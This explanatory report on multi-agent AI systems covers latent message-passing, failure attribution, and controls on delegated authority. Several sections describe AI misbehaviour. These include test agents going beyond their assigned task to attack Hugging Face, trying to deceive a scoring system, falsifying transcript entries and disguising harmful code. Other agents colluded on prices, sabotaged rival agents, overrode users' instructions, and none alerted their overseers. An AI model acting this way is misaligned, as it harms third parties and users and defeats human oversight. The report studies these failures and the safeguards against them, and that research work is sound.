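Two papers from 2025 measured the gains. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Zou, Yang and colleagues, tested teams that exchanged caches, without extra training, on mathematics, science and programming problems. The teams were up to 14.6 percent more accurate than the alternatives, produced 71 to 84 percent fewer tokens and finished about four times as fast. *Cache-to-Cache*, by Fu, Min and colleagues, connected different models through their caches, which was roughly 3 to 5 percent more accurate than exchanging text and about twice as fast.

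The two sets of figures aren't comparable. Liu declines to rank the 18 methods in the survey because their models, hardware, text lengths and definitions of delay all differ. Figures given as "up to" describe only the best case, and token counts leave out the computation a model does on hidden states.

A cache can also be far larger than the text it replaces. Suppose a model has 32 layers and stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per token in each layer. That comes to about 131 kilobytes per token, so a message of 1,000 tokens would take up 131 megabytes as a cache and about 5 kilobytes as text. The difference matters a great deal if the agents communicate over the internet, but hardly at all if they run on the same machine.

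Different models are hard to connect because their numbers have no common meaning. One model may have more layers than another, or longer lists of numbers. Even if the sizes match, each model developed its own internal arrangement in training, much as separate pairs of robots settle on opposite signals. *Cache-to-Cache* trains an extra network to translate one model's cache for another. Ten different models would need 90 translators if each had to send to every other. Training each translator also requires access to the inside of both models, as DIAL does.

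The log holds only numbers. A person could prompt the receiver to describe the message in words, but the description would be new text written by the receiver, not the message itself. Liu reports a growing preference for a mixture, with latent messages for intermediate steps between closely connected agents and ordinary language for final answers and justifications. This suits an investigator much less than a user who only wants to check the result, because the mistake that spoiled the result may lie in an intermediate step.

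### Does a readable message state what moved the agents?

Even plain English may not show why an agent acted as it did. In about a third of the failed coding runs that Khatua and colleagues read, an agent didn't do what it had promised its partner. Readable text can also contain information that a human reader wouldn't notice.

A better test, for positive listening, changes a message and checks whether the receiver behaves differently. Toquebiau and colleagues placed trained agents on an empty grid and sent them messages containing the words for a prey in a particular direction. The agents generally moved that way more often than they did without a message. The effect of "west" was less clear, because these agents tended to go left anyway. The words therefore affected the agents as their meaning would suggest, and a person could direct the agents with the same words.

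The same approach works with language-model agents if someone can run them again from the same point. Suppose the supplier's agent books 400 boxes in nine out of ten runs with the original order, but in none of ten when the order reads "400 single hinges". The original wording then very probably caused the booking. Each version has to be run several times because a language model's output varies. The furniture maker can't do this alone, since only the supplier can restart the supplier's agent.

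### Which message caused the failure?

Often nobody knows which message to test. OpenAI's test agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in July 2026, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A person spending ten seconds on each would need about 194 hours to read them all.

Researchers have therefore tried using language models to find the cause. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They collected records of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, and people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each record. Language models then attempted the same task by reading the whole record at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly narrowing the search to one half.

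The best method identified the right agent 53.5 percent of the time but the right step only 14.2 percent of the time. Reading the whole record at once worked better for finding the agent, while reading it step by step worked better for finding the step.

Later methods did better by considering how a run would have gone if an agent had acted differently. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) prompts a model to infer the hidden cause of a failure, propose a correction and predict how the run would then have gone. It found the decisive step in about 47 percent of records from automatically designed teams and 29 percent of records from hand-designed teams, compared with about 17 and 12 percent for an earlier method. *AgenTracer* (2025) trains a small model on failures whose cause is known, partly by planting errors in successful runs. On the records from Zhang and colleagues, it beat much larger general-purpose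 models by up to 18 percent. These tools could help an investigator decide where to look first, but *Abduct, Act, Predict* still missed the decisive step in about seven out of ten records from hand-designed teams.

The definition of a decisive error can also mislead, because the earliest place to fix a failure isn't necessarily where the fault lies. The order would have succeeded if the planning agent had written "400 single hinges", so its message is the earliest correctable step. But the supplier's agent could equally have prevented the mistake by asking what 400 meant. The distinction would matter if the two firms disputed who should pay for the 4,000 hinges.

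## What happened when OpenAI's test agents set up their own message board?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI meant to test in isolation found a way to leave each other messages. About 1,200 of them posted over 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Nobody had designed the message board or the rules that formed on it. The messages were mostly in abbreviated English, but OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the attack until a week after it ended.

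*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Two of the three researchers work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI let them study its records on its premises for six days.

### From a missing file to an attack

In its technical report, OpenAI traces the first notes to May, when it was still training the models. An agent needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a request for the file on an internal service for installing software packages. Many agents shared this service, and others soon found the notes and added their own. By early July, they were using the service so heavily that it failed. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed its tests on 7 July.

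One of these tests was ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw, but for some programs this is impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with such tasks and a large budget of computing time kept looking for other ways to succeed, which led them back to the shared service.

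| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents start leaving messages again. One opens what becomes the main board by asking for help with an impossible task |
| 9 July | An agent with the same task and a larger budget takes over the first agent's notes and begins assigning work |
| 10 July | An agent gets access to Hugging Face accounts and shares it on the board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems, and by the afternoon about 60 percent of posts concern the attack |
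| 12 July | Many agents stop running at the same time, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the agents that remain |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents |

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part.

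### Names, labels and mailboxes

Agents chose names for themselves, often based on their task, and usually kept them. They also labelled messages by type, such as question, answer, offer or urgent alert. A message to a particular agent typically gave the sender, the addressee and a label to put on the reply. An invented example with harmless content might look like this:

```
ASK  to FERN3  from OAK12  "Do you have notes on this task?"
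REPLY with label ANSWER-OAK12
```

The reply label made it possible to find an answer among thousands of other posts. The types serve much the same purpose as KQML's "ask" and "tell".

Wijk and colleagues used software to sort the messages by patterns in their wording, so their counts are approximate:

| Main content | Messages, 7–13 July |
|---|---|
| Information or ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions or requests | 19,261 |
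| Results | 6,716 |
| Coordination | 3,810 |
| Automatic status reports | 3,115 |

Agents also exchanged more than 5,000 files, most of them split into hundreds or thousands of separate entries.

The agents were slow to adopt one convention, the mailbox. On 9 July, an agent created a mailbox for itself because the main list had become too long, but no other agent ever used it. About five hours later, a second agent apparently had the same idea independently. Minutes later it tried to reply to a partner's mailbox, but the partner didn't have one. About five hours after that, the partner used the second agent's mailbox and then made its own. Later that day, another agent saw a mailbox, wrote that it would adopt "this new convention" and created one. By the end of 13 July, more than 19,000 messages had used mailboxes.

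As in the experiments where populations of language models settled on a letter of the alphabet, a mailbox was useful only if other agents used it too. But these agents had something in common from the start. About 95 percent of those in the attack ran on the same internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents often immediately understood messages that seemed to lack the necessary context. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Agents from different developers might take much longer to develop such conventions.

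### Who gave the assignments?

The agent that took over on 9 July became an important coordinator. It wrote that it should build a way to delegate instead of being responsible for everything itself, and it sent hundreds of assignments. Some recipients passed on parts of the work. It also appointed recruiters, which persuaded agents with little computing time left to run experiments that might ruin their own tasks but would give the others information.

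Wijk and colleagues estimate that this coordinator sent about 10 percent of all assignments while it was active. Its share fell from around 20 percent on 9 July to around 5 percent on 11 July. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received an assignment that originated with the coordinator, either directly or through other agents. Because the sample is so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17 to 48 percent.

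Most assignments therefore came from other agents, and the attack on Hugging Face had its own coordinators. The eleven most important coordinators had all stopped running by early on 12 July. The attack then slowed, but many other agents stopped at about the same time, so it's impossible to tell how much the group depended on its coordinators.

### HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP

Hundreds of agents used the same files and tools and often got in each other's way, so they developed a few words to deal with this. They called the agent responsible for a shared file or project its owner. They used HOLD to ask other agents to wait or leave something alone, VETO to block a plan that an agent had announced, and STOP to tell agents to break off what they were doing.

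Sometimes this worked well. In one team, a shared file disappeared while its owner wasn't responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because only the owner was supposed to write there. It looked up how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown to give others time to veto the plan, and then restored the file. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate.

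In another case, an agent wanted to email the owner of a private data set to ask for access, and it first asked the other agents on the board for consent. One of them vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. Judging by its name, the agent that vetoed the email was the same one that had first got access to Hugging Face accounts, and it had not objected to the attack.

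The rules also broke down in several ways:

- One agent proposed a risky step and gave others about 40 seconds to veto it. Nobody replied in time, so it went ahead.
- An agent found that another had overwritten its work despite a HOLD.
- In a message that OpenAI quotes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent complained that another had ignored its requests to pause and was blocking its work.
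- One agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action nobody wanted.

After the mix-up over names, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. As with A2A's signed agent cards, a valid signature didn't show that the sender had any right to give orders. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

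The agents' most serious mistake was a shared false belief about how their tasks were scored. Within hours, agents had found an improper way to get the answers. They concluded from a published paper that the scoring system would reject answers obtained this way, so they spent days trying to deceive it and alter their own records. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn more about the scoring. But OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check they were worried about, so they could have submitted the answers they already had. No discussion on the board corrected the error.

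### Why did agents join an attack they knew was out of scope?

The agents' instructions allowed them to attack only their assigned program. Wijk and colleagues read parts of the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes for itself before it acts. In those parts, agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and none concluded that it was allowed. Yet of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent took part.

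The investigators had a language model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scoring system or get access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared tools or credentials | 66 |
| See what turned up | 44 |
| Follow an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
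| Restart the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these labels closely. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined the attack because they thought it would help them or the group pass the test, not simply because they were told to. Many had no clear idea how it would help, though.

Agents also used the others' behaviour as a justification. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its intended scope but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another paused because it didn't want to harm real systems without authorisation. According to OpenAI, a different agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes to do so.

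A few agents held back. One decided that another agent's activity was malicious and stayed out of the attack. Another kept using its stolen access but avoided shutting down Hugging Face's computers. No agent alerted a person, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it. They wrote that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it, or they reported the problem to the message board instead.

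The reasons an agent gives may not be what caused it to act. The investigators couldn't check this by rerunning the main model with some of the messages removed, because OpenAI had shut the model down and blocked access to it after the incident.

### Why didn't readable messages help in time?

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of the earlier boards. In late May, an internal team observed an agent using one. On 27 June, a security tool reported suspicious network activity, which staff traced to test agents using the package service as an improvised message board. The staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. When the service failed a week later, the leaders handling that incident weren't aware of the board's significance.

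After the tests resumed, agents posted on the new board for 11 days before an alert led OpenAI to stop them. Like the alerts on 27 June and 5 July, it was triggered by the effects of the agents' actions on computer systems, not by anyone reading their messages. OpenAI already monitored some models' chains of thought, but mainly for agents its staff used for programming, not for agents in research tests.

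Even someone who had opened the board might have struggled to follow it, because the messages were strings of abbreviations and technical terms. Wijk and colleagues found them hard to interpret without the surrounding context. They had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' runs to provide that context, many of them several million tokens long. If the transcripts averaged only one million tokens (about 750,000 words), a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read them all.

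The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. These agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis but made serious errors. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of records. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent under study had given a harmful change to Hugging Face's code a harmless description, and the analysis didn't make the deception clear.

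The AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as some of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the analysts had lied, but couldn't rule it out.

About 7 percent of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, but more skilful changes would have been harder to detect. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which covered only around 30 percent of the activity related to the attack. The investigators got a nearly complete set on their third visit, in mid-August, and then traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that posted them.

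### How does OpenAI's own account compare?

The two investigations cover different parts of what happened. OpenAI limited Wijk and colleagues to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. Their investigation excluded the earlier training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they write that they disclosed any removal that mattered to their conclusions. OpenAI is therefore the main source on the missed warnings and the board's origins, and the outside investigators didn't check its claims about them.

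The accounts emphasize different motives. OpenAI's technical report mostly describes agents looking for solutions to steal. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scoring, though both motives were common among the 100 agents they classified. OpenAI's shorter summary also describes how much the agents worried about being scored.

OpenAI also reported that it had taught its models to work together through an official tool, and that some learned to improvise communication channels when they didn't have it. Training sometimes rewarded this improvisation. During one training run for the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

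OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that these models had tended to set up message boards like this one since at least May, and the investigators note that other companies' agents have done so too. This makes it hard to accept OpenAI's description of the incident as a rare and unexpected combination of events, at least for the improvised communication behind the attack. An attack on this scale may still have been unusual.

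OpenAI also claims that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitoring already knowing about this incident, and a new one would be much harder to detect. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June the staff who traced the activity to a message board let the test continue.

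## Why can a group of agents exceed limits that each member keeps?

A limit on each agent restricts what that agent does, but not the combined effect of all the agents' actions or what one agent can do with another's help. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." A group can break a limit even when every member always or nearly always obeys its instructions, unlike in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, where agents went beyond theirs.

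### Totals

Suppose a firm has 200 agents that query the same stock server. Each sends 10 requests a minute, the most it is allowed. The server can handle 1,000 requests a minute but receives 2,000, so it fails.

With $N$ agents and a limit of $r$ requests each, the total can reach $N \times r$. A limit of 10 protects this server only while there are 100 agents or fewer, and the person who starts the 101st may not know that. If agents can start other agents, $N$ can grow without anyone deciding to increase it. Halving the limit would protect the server from 200 agents, but it would also slow a busy agent even when the other 199 are idle.

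Spending limits have the same weakness. In an invented example from Reid and colleagues, a firm requires approval for any order above $10,000, and a purchasing agent splits its large orders into purchases of $9,999. Each purchase follows the rule, but the agent avoids the approval that the rule was meant to require for large orders.

### Combined permissions

Suppose one agent may read customer records but can't send email, and another may send email but can't read the records. Neither can send customer records to outsiders on its own. But if the two can message each other, the first can copy the records into a message and the second can email them to anyone, without either agent exceeding its own permissions.

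In their later study for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues discuss a related problem called the confused deputy, in which an agent that lacks a permission gets another agent that has it to act on its behalf. The problem is older than AI, but language models are especially prone to it because their makers generally don't train them to question the authority behind a request.

People have already exploited agents' combined permissions and abilities. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes how the hacking group GTG-1002 used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to divide an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which other Claude agents then carried out. Safeguards that examined each task separately missed the campaign. The hackers split the tasks deliberately, so the case shows that the method works but not that agents would use it unprompted.

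### Conditions lost in delegation

A manager at the furniture maker wants hinges by Saturday but doesn't want to pay extra without being asked:

| Sender and recipient | Request |
|---|---|
| Manager to planning agent | Get 400 hinges here by Saturday, but ask me before paying a surcharge |
| Planning agent to supplier's agent | Deliver 400 hinges by Saturday. Surcharges need approval |
| Supplier's agent to courier's agent | Deliver 400 hinges by Saturday |

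The courier's agent follows every instruction it received and books a Saturday delivery with a surcharge. Conditions like this are easy to lose because the job can go ahead without them, while a missing quantity or address would probably stop it. If each handoff has a 95 percent chance of preserving the condition, the chance that it survives five handoffs is only 77 percent ($0.95^5$).

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured a similar loss of facts. They had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, such as one for teenagers, and then answer ten factual questions about each article. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite, a loss of about 6 percent per rewrite. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and rewriting an article humorously invites more changes than passing on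 a work order, so the test is better evidence that small losses accumulate than of how much a current agent would lose.

### Rare errors, multiplied

Suppose agents follow a rule in 99.9 percent of their actions, and their errors are independent. In 10,000 actions, the expected number of breaches is 10. The chance of no breach at all is

$$0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.000045,$$

or about 1 in 22,000.

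If 100 agents take 100 actions each, any one of them has about a 90 percent chance of never breaking the rule. An inspector who checks a single agent will probably find nothing wrong, even though at least one agent in the group is almost certain to break the rule. The error rate would have to be about one in 195,000 actions for the group to have a 95 percent chance of completing all 10,000 without a breach.

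### Copies of one model don't fail independently

This calculation assumes that one agent's error doesn't make another's more likely. Copies of the same model with similar instructions tend to make the same mistakes in the same situations. In the extreme case, 10,000 copies all face the same situation at once and all respond identically:

| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of breaches | 10 | 10 |
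| Chance of no breach | 0.0045% | 99.9% |
| Chance of 10,000 breaches | Practically zero | 0.1% |

The average is the same, but identical agents will usually have no failures until they all fail together. A long period without incidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a group of copies than for a varied group. Real groups fall between the two columns.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a set of experiments with groups of Claude agents, shows how similarly copies of a model can behave. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their separate versions of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another test, agents were free to build anything impressive, and over half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other.

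Mixing models helps only partly. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of over 350 models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Different models can also mislead each other. In mid-2025, agents from several companies were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment where agents share a chat and files. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file named after the list. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

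### Overloaded queues and fixed prices

Anthropic's experiments include a real version of the overloaded server. Agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Sending frequent requests makes sense for one agent that wants its job done, but when all of them do it, hardly any jobs get through.

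In Anthropic's pricing experiment, three to eight agents, each aiming to maximise its own profit, sold goods that cost them all the same amount. They played a Bertrand game, in which buyers go to the cheapest seller. Each seller can gain by slightly undercutting the others, so in theory competition pushes prices down to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

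Anthropic reports that the agents still colluded without direct communication, by matching each other's prices to the penny on a public board. Matching prices don't prove collusion, because fully competitive sellers with equal costs would also charge the same price. The test is whether the price stays above cost, and Anthropic doesn't give the prices for this version. The agreements in the private channel are much clearer evidence of collusion.

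An agent can't fix prices alone, so testing a single agent wouldn't reveal this behaviour. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that some risks are absent when agents operate individually. Similar agents don't always cooperate, either. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players do well by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and cheated at the same time, which lowered their rewards.

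### Do agents achieve more as a group?

A group may also exceed a limit on ability. Forty-five agents working together might be dangerous even if a developer judged the model safe because one agent can't do much damage.

Anthropic gave 45 agents a computer each, a shared forum and the same instruction to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and valid. For comparison, other agents worked independently on assigned parts of the code.

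With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The group therefore found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of its flaws were outside the core code that the independent agents had to search. Within the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable. A group using the less capable Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

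The test therefore doesn't show that cooperation made agents much more efficient at finding flaws. Cooperation did change which flaws they found, since only 12 turned up under both methods. The group's members built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anderson argues that cooperation would help more in a real attack, where agents have to combine several flaws and act before the defenders respond.

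Agents found it harder to cooperate when their work depended on each other's. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. The games were all bad, but the five models worked together in different ways:

| Model | How the agents worked |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | They edited the same files but left most of their proposed changes out of the shared code |
| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | They got most changes accepted, mainly by keeping to their own files |
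| Sonnet 5 | They shared files and still got most changes accepted |

Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

### Whom do agents believe?

In one trust experiment, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as choosing a route, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent's instructions didn't mention that any source might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by comparing them. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62 percent.

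A second experiment tested whether agents would listen to another agent with new information. Groups of four chose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts known to all four agents pointed to the wrong option, but individual agents also had facts that pointed to the right one. In 400 trials per model, Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85 percent of the time and groups of the other models only 17 to 36 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups that chose wrongly failed at a decision that any member could have made alone with the same facts.

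Anthropic warns that simply making agents more suspicious would help in the test with a liar but hurt in the group decision test, where agents need to trust a lone colleague. But Mythos 5 did best in both tests, so a more capable model can apparently improve at both.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic also tested what agents do when their instructions conflict. Three copies of the same model each had to convert the same Python program, running on a shared computer, into a different language. None knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran 120 trials per model, each up to four hours long.

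With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They locked each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. For example, an Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust version identify itself as TypeScript so that a rival's monitoring program would leave it alone. The agents had enough access to do these things, but they broke limits that nobody had thought to write down.

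In most trials with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent shut out the others or the agents never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of trials ended in a truce that all three agents accepted, though the agents often locked each other out first and reversed this later. Anthropic concludes that models better at carrying out tasks aren't necessarily better at coordinating and can be quicker to use force.

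In many of the truces, agents removed their hostile code, explained the conflict and asked for a person to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent admitted, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon" (a hidden background program).

In several Mythos 5 trials, the agents settled the matter themselves by testing which language was fastest. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, had reasoned that it would probably win and that it should avoid seeming to pick a measure that favoured it. The other two agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

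The truce did less damage than continued sabotage, and at least two users had to be disappointed because the shared program couldn't be converted into all three languages at once. The title of a blog post about the experiments, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), nevertheless presents the truce as a loss for the users.

But the agents had no authority to decide which user should win. One user might have wanted TypeScript because the firm's programmers knew it, and a speed contest would ignore that. The contest ended the conflict but failed as a way to carry out the users' wishes. Stopping to ask a person would have left the choice with the users. The 98 percent figure includes both kinds of truce, so it doesn't show how often the agents stopped to ask.

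### Which predicted risks now have evidence?

In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues distinguished three ways in which groups of agents can fail. Agents with the same goal may miscoordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that should compete may collude. Anthropic's experiments contain all three, in the game, the conversion task and the pricing test. Hammond and colleagues also listed seven risk factors that make such failures more likely:

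| Risk factor | What it means | Evidence by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things | Clear in the group decision test |
| Network effects | Links and shared models spread or synchronise errors | Clear in tests, and in the AI Village |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours harmful behaviour | One developer's training results |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents' reactions to each other escalate | Clear in the conversion test |
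| Commitment and trust | Agents can't rely on promises, or bind themselves to harmful ones | Limited, mainly the speed contest |
| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities its members lack | Disputed |
| Multi-agent security | Groups create new means of attack and new weaknesses | Real attacks |

The evidence on selection pressures comes from Anthropic's training. According to Anderson, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels and refuse refunds in a simulated business competition after Anthropic trained it to resist hostile agents. Anthropic also blamed training specifically for business tasks. The behaviour disappeared when the company left out the business training for Opus 4.8, so that training was a likely cause.

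Emergent agency is the hardest to establish. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no case involving advanced AI agents. Anderson thinks the July 2026 attack could be one, but adds that contact with the group may instead have made each agent behave worse. We would expect much the same messages and actions under either explanation, so it is hard to tell from the records which is correct.

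### How much of this is specific to AI agents?

A sceptic could say that Anthropic built these failures into its tests. It gave copies of its own models the same instructions, or instructions that couldn't all be fulfilled, and let them run without supervision. The most striking queue figure comes from a single run. Anthropic expects agents in real use to behave less uniformly, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude. It says behaviour it saw in real use inspired the conversion test, but it doesn't describe that behaviour.

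Engineers have also long dealt with many of the faults in ordinary software, such as programs that overload a server by retrying too often. Hammond and colleagues mention two simple pricing programs that kept reacting to each other in 2011 until a biology textbook on Amazon was listed at $24 million. They also discuss the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when stocks lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes. Later studies found that trading algorithms contributed to the crash but didn't cause it.

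The sceptic is right that the overloaded queue can be explained without referring to what agents want or believe. But in the conversion test, the agents wrote new code to get past each other's defences. An ordinary program that retries too often doesn't disguise itself when another program tries to stop it. A control that works against a fixed program may therefore fail against an agent that can look for a way around it.

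Real groups with more varied models would probably make fewer identical choices than Anthropic's did. But variety wouldn't protect the stock server from 2,000 requests a minute, or stop one agent from emailing the records that another can read.

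## What keeps a group of agents within its limits, and how well?

The most dependable limits on a group of agents are enforced by ordinary software before an action takes effect, using one record for the whole group. Prompts, training and human supervision also help, but they fail more easily. Even good enforcement covers only the actions that pass through the software and the rules that someone wrote down.

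### Authority that can only shrink

Suppose a manager at the furniture maker lets the planning agent read stock levels, order supplies and book deliveries. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the manager sign a delegation token, a digital document that identifies the manager and the agent and can list what the agent may do. The token also states when the permission expires or where a service can check whether the manager has withdrawn it. A supplier's software can verify the signature and refuse any request outside the list.

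South and colleagues don't consider a prompt reliable enough for such limits, because a model may interpret a term like "sensitive data" differently from case to case. They would still let people describe permissions in ordinary language. A language model would turn the description into formal rules, the person would check them, and conventional software would enforce them. South and colleagues leave open how accurately models translate such descriptions.

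Their token covers the step from a person to an agent. If that agent delegates to others, its authority should narrow at each step. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes an agent's scope as $S = (R, A, D, X)$, where $R$, $A$ and $D$ are the resources, kinds of action and classes of data it may use, and $X$ contains pairs of actions that it must never combine. When one agent (the parent) delegates to another, software works out the second agent's scope from the parent's scope and the scope of the second agent's role:

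$$\begin{aligned} R_{\text{new}} &= R_{\text{parent}} \cap R_{\text{role}} \\ A_{\text{new}} &= A_{\text{parent}} \cap A_{\text{role}} \\ D_{\text{new}} &= D_{\text{parent}} \cap D_{\text{role}} \\ X_{\text{new}} &= X_{\text{parent}} \cup X_{\text{role}} \end{aligned}$$

When one agent delegates to another, the second agent gets only the permissions that appear in both agents' scopes, but all the prohibitions that appear in either. Suppose a planning agent may order supplies and book deliveries, and it delegates to an agent whose role covers booking deliveries and sending email. The second agent can then only book deliveries. Software outside the model enforces these rules, so no agent can pass on a permission it doesn't have.

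The same method could preserve the manager's condition about surcharges, which disappeared from the requests in the earlier example. The software would carry the condition as a rule, so no agent would have to repeat it, but the courier's software would also have to enforce it.

### Remembering what the group has done

The forbidden pairs in $X$ stop one agent from emailing customer records that another has read, which narrower permissions don't do. The software checks each request against everything the group has done in the same session, so once any agent has read the records, the software refuses requests to send email outside the firm.

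*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes a similar rule, under which no session may combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change or contact the outside world. Sub-agents inherit the session's history, and an agent can't clear it by giving up a permission or requesting a new session. However, the rule can't track data that an agent passes to an unrelated principal. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) proposes checking the content of each action as well, for example to catch a phone number from one agent's contacts appearing in another's calendar notes.

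Muruaga proves that no forbidden combination can get through if the list includes every dangerous combination and the software decides on requests one at a time. If it checked "read records" and "send email" at the same time, both could pass because neither would yet be in the history.

Muruaga tested the enforcement separately from the model's judgement by inserting a known harmful action after an agent's first legitimate one. In all four subject areas of AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks, data theft fell from 75–100 percent of cases to zero. A further check, which compares each action with the declared purpose of the task, reduced destructive actions from 38.6 to 4.0 percent. Each decision took well under a thousandth of a second, but the agents' utility score on AgentDojo fell by 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points, depending on the settings. These results come from one independent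 researcher testing their own design.

Such a system limits what agents can do but doesn't make them choose well. An agent with permission to order hinges can still order 4,000 by mistake. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) adds that cryptography can stop later delegations from expanding a permission, but that the original permission may have come from a model's judgement. If that permission was too broad, the cryptography doesn't correct it.

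### Five allowances and one budget

Suppose the planning agent may spend £500 and delegates to five sub-agents that buy hinges, screws, glue, sandpaper and packaging. It lets each spend up to £200. Each sub-agent has less authority than the planning agent, but together they can spend £1,000.

If $B$ is the planning agent's budget and $b_i$ is the limit on sub-agent $i$, shrinking authority guarantees only that $b_i \le B$ for each one. Keeping the group within budget requires

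$$\sum_i \text{spending}_i \le B.$$

Muruaga's theorem about damage has the same gap. It proves that no agent can reach more than the agent above it, but it doesn't add up what several sub-agents of the same parent can do. There are two ways to close the gap:

| Rule | Most that one sub-agent can spend | Most that all five can spend |
|---|---|---|
| Keep each limit below the parent's | £200 | £1,000 |
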